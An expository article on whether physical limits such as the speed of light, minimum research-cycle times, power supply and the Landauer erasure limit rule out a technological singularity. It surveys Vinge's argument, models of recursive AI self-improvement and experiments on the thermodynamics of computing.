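# Physical Limits and the Technological Singularity: What Physics Rules Out for a Superintelligence

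## Vinge's singularity and the kinds of limit it could meet

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive events, and after which human forecasts stop working. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Physics limits what any machine can do, such as how fast it can send a signal or how much information it can store in a given space. A machine far more intelligent than people would still be made of matter and run on energy, so the same limits would apply to it. Whether they would make much difference depends on how high they are and on what the singularity is supposed to be.

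### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He described four ways such intelligence could arise. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. A system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, whatever its origin, is usually called a superintelligence.

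All of these routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge also based his date on hardware, by extending the steady curve along which computers had improved for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected progress to become much faster after the singularity, and he based his argument on evolution. Natural selection tests each change on living animals, only as fast as they breed and die. People can run through possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

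Part of this idea dates back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed any person in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. He called the runaway improvement that would result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

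By "weak superhumanity" Vinge meant a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind that is better in kind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what that would be. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, but he allowed that the result might be different if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Limits on how fast circuits switch or signals travel directly cap weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity could come from the way a mind is organised, and no formula in physics gives the best possible organisation.

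Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity never came. He started from a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware, such as silicon chips, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority put the largest computers of 1992 within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

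Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, the singularity might never happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Hardware would be very powerful and signal processing superb, but no machine would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, though progress would end.

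The limit in this scenario comes from the difficulty of design, not from a law of physics. But Vinge's argument depends on physics allowing hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He expected the software to be hard to write, with many false starts, and so thought self-aware machines would arrive only once such hardware existed. A physical limit just above the brain's level would undermine his forecast, even though it would permit a machine as capable as a person.

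### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" can cause confusion because it also has a technical meaning. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x is undefined at x = 0, and its magnitude grows without bound as x approaches 0. Some writers have applied this meaning literally to technology. They describe a finite-time singularity, in which growth in a mathematical model passes every finite level before a fixed date.

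An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came up in an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Suppose that computers as capable as people do the research that makes computers faster, and that they need two years to double the speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When the economist Robin Hanson attacked the model, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives a growth equation that also reaches infinity at a fixed time.

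Any physical ceiling, however high, refutes a prediction of this sort. In Yudkowsky's example, the sixty-first doubling would have to take about 55 trillionths of a second, in which light travels about 1.6 centimetres. The machines would have to design, build and switch on their successors in that time. Real growth would have to fall behind the prediction well before then.

Vinge used the word "singularity" to convey a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He explained this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection of comments on the idea that Hanson invited in 1998. One commentator, Peter McCluskey, complained that the word's mathematical overtones encourage apocalyptic thinking. Vinge agreed that its greatest weakness is the suggestion that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". The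 inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the term, took a similar view in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing further.

A singularity in Vinge's sense can occur even if physics limits how capable an intelligence can become. Chess has only 64 squares and fixed rules, yet a weak player cannot predict a strong program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. The prediction fails because of the difference in ability, which can be large even when ability has an upper limit. A physical limit would prevent the singularity only if it lay at or near the human level.

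The weak player can still predict that he will lose, and several of the commentators pressed this point against Vinge. He had written of an opaque wall across the future, but in the discussion he claimed only that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to this claim, but later complained that it left the concept with little content beyond the expectation of big changes once superhumans exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. Some could be true and others false, and physics bears on each differently. A physical ceiling rules out infinite speed, permits superintelligence if the ceiling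 lies far enough above the brain, and makes prediction a little easier by ruling out some futures.

### Fundamental limits, engineering limits and limits of mathematics

A fundamental limit follows from the laws of physics and applies to a machine of any design. The standard example is the speed of light. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who contributed to Hanson's collection, explained that few physicists expect anyone to exceed it because, under special relativity, a person who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. A fundamental limit could be overcome only if the physics behind it were wrong or incomplete. Vinge allowed for this when he remarked that some of the barriers people now regard as immutable may be misconceptions.

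An engineering limit holds for a given technology and may disappear when the technology changes. Anders Sandberg, who also wrote for the collection, gave the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. If the 1998 trend continued, components would reach the nanometre scale around 2020. Sandberg asked what would happen if the necessary parts were not ready by then. He thought the industry might lower its expectations or turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. In the second case, computing would keep growing even though the obstacle remained.

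Vinge worried more about engineering than about physics. He suggested, half seriously, a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Under this rule, if hardware were already a million times more effective than some baseline, a further millionfold improvement would only double what software could do, because the base-ten logarithm would rise from 6 to 12. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he pointed out that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But in September 1998, in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, he ranked a failure to manage complexity, which would prevent a singularity, as the second most likely outcome. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a lecture to computer-systems specialists, describes how this failure could spread. Large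 software projects would collapse, research in physics and materials science would flounder for want of good software, and hardware would then level off too.

A mathematical limit would apply to a machine even if the laws of physics were different. Nielsen mentioned the classification of topological spaces, which are, loosely, shapes considered without regard to stretching or bending. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can classify all such shapes, however fast the computer or large its memory. A machine or a person may still be able to classify many particular shapes, because the proof covers only the general problem.

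### Units

Putting numbers on these limits requires units of information, energy and power. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so 20 bits can identify one item among about a million. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a 100-watt lamp uses 360,000 joules in an hour.

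A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second. Dividing a processor's power in watts by its speed gives the energy used per operation. For example, a processor that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 1,000 watts uses 10<sup>−12</sup> joules, a trillionth of a joule, for each operation. If that energy fell by one order of magnitude, the same power supply could support ten times as much computation.

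### The dispute over physical limits in 1998

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, stated the physical objection most bluntly in Hanson's collection. He wrote that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, because "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and such terms always exist. The phrase comes from the mathematics of physical systems, such as a weight on a spring that is pushed in time with its natural rhythm. Without friction, the equation gives swings that grow forever. With friction that rises in proportion to speed, the swings level off at a height of F/(cω), where F is the strength of the push, c the strength of the friction and ω the rate of the rhythm.

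Benford was right that a resistive term prevents an infinity, but the limit it sets may be too high to matter. If c is very small, the amplitude F/(cω) is still enormous, and a spring whose swings would level off at a thousand times the first one will break long before then. Whether a resistive term would spare humanity any of the singularity's effects depends on the term's size, which Benford did not estimate.

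Vinge also grouped quite different kinds of resistance together as resistive terms. They included glitches, failures of power and support, hostility from the people left behind, and the "tough laws of the universe", which would keep even those who had passed through the singularity from flying faster than light. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, answered that a superintelligence might get around the resistive terms, and that interruptions might only be temporary. This is a fair reply about power cuts, which are engineering problems, but it fails for the speed of light. Vinge accepted that nothing would become infinite, but he disputed Benford's argument that command of physical power would depend on dealings with the rest of humanity. He thought it plausible that superhuman entities would soon have their own infrastructure.

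The philosopher Max More thought the resistance would come from the slowness of the world outside the machine. A human-level mind running at great speed would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and to change anything on a large scale it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". These delays are real, but most of them are engineering limits. More made an exception for a world that had advanced robots and nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) before it had a superintelligence.

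Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, doubted that raw hardware would be enough. He wrote that if engineers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only a lot of very fast insects. This is close to Vinge's point about the dog. Chislenko also thought that development might meet natural limits to growth, which might turn it in new directions without stopping it.

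Yudkowsky took the opposite extreme, listing the macroscopic laws of physics among the principles that would not survive the singularity. He argued that ordinary matter is wasteful, since a basketball in flight uses a vast number of particles to carry out one simple calculation, and that a superintelligence would put those particles to better use. But rearranging matter in this way would leave the underlying laws in force.

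Nielsen objected to treating everything that physics allows as both achievable and beyond analysis. He argued that people do not yet know all the limits and can discover new ones without new physics. In 1982, for example, two groups used only elementary facts of quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure its success. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable.

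Bostrom thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction depends on an assumption about what such a system would want, which physics cannot provide. The speed of light limits how fast the wave could spread, whatever the system wants.

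## Whether self-improvement can run to infinity

Forecasts in which machine capability becomes infinite on a fixed date usually rest on the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>. Here A is a measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes how much faster a more capable system improves itself. If r is 2, a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast.

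### The growth equation

When r is 0, capability rises in a straight line. When r is ½ it rises with the square of time, and when r is 1 it rises exponentially, so every doubling takes equally long. For any r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a constant factor of 2<sup>r−1</sup>. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time, so capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. If capability starts at A<sub>0</sub>, the time until that date is

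t<sub>∞</sub> = 1 / (k(r − 1)A<sub>0</sub><sup>r−1</sup>).

With r = 2, a starting capability of 1 and k = 1 per year, capability becomes infinite after one year. It reaches 2 after six months and 4 after nine months, and it passes 1,000 with less than nine hours of the year left. With r = 1.1, capability still becomes infinite, but it takes ten years.

Research has rarely had returns this high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a constant number of researchers, the exponent has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because new ideas become harder to find.

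AI could raise the exponent by supplying the researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the algebra in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in August. He starts from a standard economic model of innovation, dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>, where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when many people do research at once, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and these systems do all the research. L is then the available computing power multiplied by A, so the exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.4, for example, the exponent would be 0.6 with a fixed human workforce and 1.3 with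 AI researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation with a related model, in which higher economic output also pays for more research. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

A model that counts efficiency in this way describes a growing supply of AI labour. The individual AI researchers need not become more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what an intelligence explosion could do. He is also unsure whether anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. The equation might describe growth well over many orders of magnitude and fail only near the end.

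Growth can outpace every exponential and still never reach infinity. For example, if capability's continuously compounded monthly growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily by 10 percentage points each month, capability follows the curve e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months. It rises more than a thousandfold in the first year and about three trillionfold in two, but it is finite on every date. Economists' models usually miss this possibility because they assume that the growth rate depends on a fixed power of capability. Ord's more general test adds up the time each small gain in capability takes, from the starting level upwards without limit. A singularity occurs only if the total is finite. Measurements over a limited range of capability can't settle this, because growth that is slow at one level may speed up enough at higher levels to make the total finite.

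### Improvement in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system that builds its successor works in rounds. It has to write code, run experiments, and train and test the new system before that system can start the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the process to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Steps that short make little difference, but in AI development they can last months or years.

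If every round of self-improvement takes equally long, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount of capability. Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a fixed date exactly when it meets two conditions. The Zeno condition is that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The boundlessness condition is that capability passes any given finite level after enough rounds.

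Generation times can shrink towards zero without adding up to a finite total, as the Zeno condition requires. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. If the nth generation takes 1/n² years instead, the total is about 1.64 years. Hans Moravec found this threshold in his own equations, where a singularity follows if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

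Larger gains per round cannot compensate for round durations that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2<sup>A</sup>, which is already an enormous gain when A is 100, yet there is no singularity. In another, the nth round takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to capability. The gains shrink but still add up to infinity, and all the rounds fit into about 101 years.

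Any minimum generation time, however short, therefore rules out a singularity. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and 365 finite gains make a finite total. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a related result with a continuous model in which each improvement speeds up research only after a delay τ. His reproduction number R divides the strength of this feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When R is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains later, but their growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the gains double every six months at best. More money or computing power cannot raise this maximum unless it strengthens the feedback or shortens the delay.

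Each round of self-improvement probably has a minimum duration. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the whole, and improvements to it would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the delays similarly, with software the shortest and chip production, which requires new factories, the longest. Most of these are engineering limits that better technology could lower. The speed of light adds a fundamental limit, since a signal needs about three billionths of a second to cross a machine one metre wide.

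Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion could go through four phases. He assumes that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and capability again grows exponentially, at a much higher rate.
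4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Physics could set the ceiling on self-improvement, but a shortage of training data or the limits of a particular type of chip or algorithm could stop growth much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two procedures, each using half of its computing power. If AI research can improve only one of them, the system can become at most twice as efficient, even if that procedure eventually needs no computing power at all. Progress would speed up for a while and then stop, unless AI also learned to improve the other procedure.

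### Solomonoff's example with limits added

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published an earlier model in 1985 that resembles Yudkowsky's example of computers that double their own speed. In both, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 24 months, computing speed becomes infinite after 48 months.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, and that computers can become only about a million times faster. That takes 20 doublings, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. The first five take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 46.5 months and make computers 32 times faster. Without the one-month minimum, the sixth would take about three weeks and later ones even less, so the last fifteen take a month each. Growth therefore stops after 61.5 months.

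Without the floor, the twentieth doubling would have finished about two minutes before the 48 months were up. The floor removes the infinity, but it delays the millionfold gain by only 13.5 months. People who expected a singularity at the end of the fourth year would instead face computers a million times faster early in the sixth. Whether this is much of a reprieve depends on how short a round can be:

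| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|
| No floor | 4 years |
| 1 week | 4 years and 3 months |
| 1 month | 5 years and 2 months |
| 6 months | 12 years |
| 1 year | 21 years |
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 40 years |

The height of the ceiling matters less to the timing. With a one-month floor on doubling time, raising the ceiling from a millionfold to a trillionfold would allow 20 more doublings and add only 20 months. How far hardware and software can improve is a separate question.

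The example optimistically assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Ord points out that faster chips have required more and more researchers and capital. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much research as the last, it would take three-quarters as long as the last, and speed would become infinite after eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every doubling would take 24 months and a millionfold gain would take 40 years.

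Burtsev's simulations also combine a delay with a ceiling. He fixed the delay at half a year and placed artificial general intelligence, defined as broad competence across a specified set of tasks, halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80% of it. Moving from general intelligence to superintelligence took 72 years without feedback and about five months with the strongest feedback he tried. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet show which is realistic. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about dates, but they show that a very fast transition is possible even with a delay and a ceiling.

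Progress could also become dangerously fast if it sped up only once. Ord gives the example of AI systems that make research ten times faster but never speed it up further. People would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Limits from power and heat

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive conditions for "no singularity" from the power supply and cooling of data centres. They write I for capability and p for the exponent that Ord calls r. If I grows at a rate of at least aI<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1, it becomes infinite in finite time. If p is 1 or less and a stays below some maximum, I does not become infinite in finite time. Jafari and colleagues then convert physical limits into limits on the rate of improvement. A data centre with a fixed power supply can perform only so many operations per second,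 because each one uses energy and releases heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer must release for each bit it erases.

A limit on operations limits capability only if the capability each operation can produce is also limited. In the framework, capability grows at a rate of roughly C<sup>α</sup>D<sup>β</sup>η(I)<sup>γ</sup>, where C is computing power, D is data and η(I) is the efficiency of the algorithms at capability I. A fixed power supply caps C, but η can still rise as the system becomes more capable. Suppose that C and D are constant, γ is 1 and η is proportional to I². Capability then grows at a rate proportional to I², which is the singular equation with an exponent of 2. In this model, a single data centre would reach infinite capability with no increase in its power supply. Excluding that result requires assuming that efficiency has a ceiling or rises slowly enough.

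Some evidence supports an assumption of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2025 research that found that improvements in algorithms have mostly helped large systems. They illustrate the pattern with an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of T² and A × T, where T is the computing power used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If T stays fixed, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. Real algorithms depend on scale, but nobody has shown that they depend on it this strongly.

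Jafari and colleagues measure capability on a scale that has an upper limit. They compare a system's error on a set of benchmarks with the lowest error any system could achieve. Capability rises by one unit each time the ratio between the two falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. A system that starts with 20 times the minimum error can therefore gain at most ln 20, or about three units. If the minimum is correct, infinite capability is impossible on this scale, however much power is available. Their definition of a singularity also includes a growth rate that becomes infinite while capability stays finite, and the upper limit does not rule that out.

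Jafari and colleagues also propose that operators estimate p from their own records, as the percentage by which the growth rate changes when capability changes by 1%. The estimate depends on where the capability scale has its zero. Suppose that capability rises from 10 to 11, a gain of 10%, and the growth rate rises by 20%. Then p is about 2. If the zero were ten units lower, capability would rise from 20 to 21, a gain of only 5%, and p would be about 4. They set the zero at the level of capability on an arbitrary reference date.

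A change of scale can even create an infinity. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an example from chess, a game that has a perfect strategy. Suppose a perfect player scores 1, and a program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. The score stays finite, but if skill is measured as 1/(1 − score), it becomes infinite at the end of the year. Ord makes a similar point about the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable, but a machine that never fails at a narrow set of tasks may still be poor at everything else.

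### The view from outside and inside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expected the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he added that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a singularity. He then asked who would notice, imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world, whom he called insiders, and ordinary people watching from outside.

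If extra computing power sped up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the minds would notice no change in their own world, but they would see the outside world slow down if they could observe it. If computing speed went to infinity on a fixed date, they would live through an endless future before that date, while the outside world appeared to come to a halt.

People outside would see the insiders' affairs speed up until they could no longer follow them. For a time they could make recordings and study them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually their recording equipment would also be too slow, and they could measure only crude statistical properties, like those used to describe a gas. Even good recordings might not help, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without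 anyone inside or outside being able to observe it.

The one-month floor in the Solomonoff example shows how far the views from outside and inside can differ. From outside, the last fifteen doublings take a month each. Insiders who think at the full speed of the hardware would be running more than 500,000 times faster by the twentieth doubling, so the month it takes would feel like almost 44,000 years. All twenty doublings would feel like about 87,000 years, compared with 40 years without the floor. Growth that people see as very rapid would seem to the machines almost at a standstill as they waited for a factory or an experiment to finish.

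Hutter also warned against treating speed as intelligence. If a mind runs faster but its surroundings do not speed up, it can think longer about each thing it observes. But it observes less in each hour of its own time, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed. He suspected that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. If the extra computing power were instead used to add minds running at the same speed, no individual mind would become more intelligent, though the society as a whole might.

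### The feedback loop in 2026

In 2026 the loop was probably too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but it was getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues measured AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself, with no additional staff or computing power, if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, assuming that a 16-point rise since February 2025 had made research four times as productive, as engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in a survey. They think the engineers very likely overestimated, which would make the true average lower still, though the latest models may have had a larger effect than the average. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026),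 a note by two of the paper's co-authors, describes the calculation as "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites several researchers who think that AI agents working alone have so far made only the easiest improvements. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). The amount of research they completed may have grown much more slowly.

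## The energy cost of computing, and machines that could avoid it

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum, called the Landauer limit, in 1961. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

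The limit applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. A machine that erased very little could in principle compute using very little energy, and a colder machine would need less energy for each erasure.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Picture a one-bit memory as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball lies in the left valley when the bit is 0 and in the right valley when it is 1. Erasing the bit means putting the ball in the left valley, wherever it started. The limit follows in four steps:

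1. Before the erasure, the ball is equally likely to be in either valley. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For equally likely states it is k times the natural logarithm of their number, so the memory has an entropy of k ln 2.
2. After the erasure, the ball can be in only one valley. The memory's entropy is now k ln 1, which is zero.
3. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings can't fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
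4. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. Since Q/T must be at least k ln 2, Q must be at least kT ln 2.

A machine can avoid using this energy if it keeps enough information to work out what the bit was. For example, if it has a second copy of the bit, it can check the copy to decide whether the ball needs moving. The first memory ends up at 0, but no information is lost.

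Ordinary logic gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, and the 0 doesn't reveal which pair it was. If the inputs are random, two bits go in and about 0.81 come out. The gate loses 1.19 bits, and at room temperature it must release at least 3.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules as heat.

Landauer's result also offers an answer to a nineteenth-century puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny "demon" that opens and closes a trapdoor between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, even though the sorting seems to require no energy. But the demon has to record what each molecule is doing, and it must eventually clear its memory to make room. Clearing the memory takes at least as much energy as the sorting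 provides.

### Laboratory tests

According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the first experiment to verify the limit used a single bead trapped in two energy valleys. Physicists in Lyon carried it out and first reported it in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

The bead was made of silica, about two micrometres across, and floated in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, creating an energy valley at each spot that attracted the bead. At high laser power, the energy barrier between the valleys was more than 8 kT high, so jostling by water molecules would have taken about 50 minutes, on average, to knock the bead across.

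To erase the bit, the team first dimmed the laser until the hill was only 2.2 kT high. They then moved the water cell faster and faster, so that the drag of the water pushed the bead towards the left valley. Then they stopped the cell and raised the hill again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and the team used the bead's movements to calculate how much heat the push had released. They repeated the procedure a few hundred times for each setting.

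The slower the push, the less heat it released. The heat fitted the curve kT(ln 2 + 8.15/τ), where τ is the duration of the push in seconds. On this curve, a 5-second push releases 2.3 kT and a 30-second push just under 1 kT. When the team fitted the curve without assuming Landauer's value, the heat for an infinitely slow push was 0.72 kT. The predicted value is 0.693 kT, and the measurements had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT.

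The limit applies only to the average heat released per erasure. Some individual erasures released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because the water molecules happened to push the bead in the right direction.

The test had some weaknesses. The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong valley, and the minimum heat is lower for a procedure that often fails, because it doesn't fully erase the bit. At a success rate of 80%, the minimum is only 0.19 kT. Bérut and colleagues therefore relied mainly on settings that succeeded at least 95% of the time, and averaged the heat over the successful runs. They also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the hill, though simulations suggested it was only about 10% of the limit.

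*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the earlier test as one of partial erasure. The 2014 experiment used a trap that tracks a particle and pushes it back with electric forces, which lets the experimenters create valleys of almost any shape. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists further tests with nanomagnets, single atoms and superconducting circuits.

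*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews another experiment, which tested the other half of Landauer's claim. Researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any known information, and the process released much less energy than kT ln 2. A computer can therefore handle a bit while releasing less energy than the limit, as long as it doesn't erase the bit.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit took less than the usual minimum of kT ln 2 of work on average, because one valley was wider than the other. A ball in the wide valley has more places to be, so its entropy falls by less than k ln 2 when it moves there. The second law still holds, but it sets a lower minimum for this memory.

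### Why practical erasure costs more

In the bead experiment, pushing the bead through the water faster creates more friction, and halving the time doubles the heat released beyond the Landauer limit. Most other memories also release more heat when they switch quickly.

Reliability also takes energy. Thermal jostling flips a stored bit at a rate proportional to e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, where E is the height of the hill. Each additional 2.3 kT of height makes accidental flips ten times rarer. A hill of about 8 kT kept the bead in place for 50 minutes. Storing a bit for ten years, about 100,000 times as long, would take a hill of about 20 kT. In simulations of the Lyon experiment, raising the hill from 8 kT to 15 kT increased the success rate from about 94% to about 99%.

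A high energy barrier between a bit's two states doesn't have to waste energy, because a machine that raises and lowers the barrier slowly can recover most of the energy it puts in. Ordinary chips don't do this. They store a bit as electric charge on a wire, with an energy of ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the charge the wire holds per volt. To change the bit, a transistor drains the charge, and all this energy becomes heat.

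*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing low-energy circuits, explains why this waste is hard to avoid in ordinary logic. A circuit can recover the charge only if it still has the information needed to reverse its steps. If it has discarded the inputs, it loses all the switching energy, which in present chips is far above the Landauer limit.

### Logic gates that keep their inputs

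Reversible computing avoids this loss by using gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. One example is the Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the same answer as an AND gate:

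| Bits going in | Bits coming out | AND of the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Every row has a different output, so no information is lost, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. Edward Fredkin devised another gate of this kind, which swaps two bits only if a third is 1. Either gate is enough to build any digital circuit.

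Each gate leaves behind unneeded bits. A calculation with a trillion AND gates might leave a trillion of them, or 125 gigabytes, and erasing them at the end would use the energy that the gates had saved. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett, of IBM, found a way to avoid erasing them. The computer saves all its intermediate results, copies the answer to a separate place, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the unneeded bits to zero without erasing them. If the answer is 1,000 bits long, the computer eventually has to erase about 1,000 bits plus the input, instead of a trillion.

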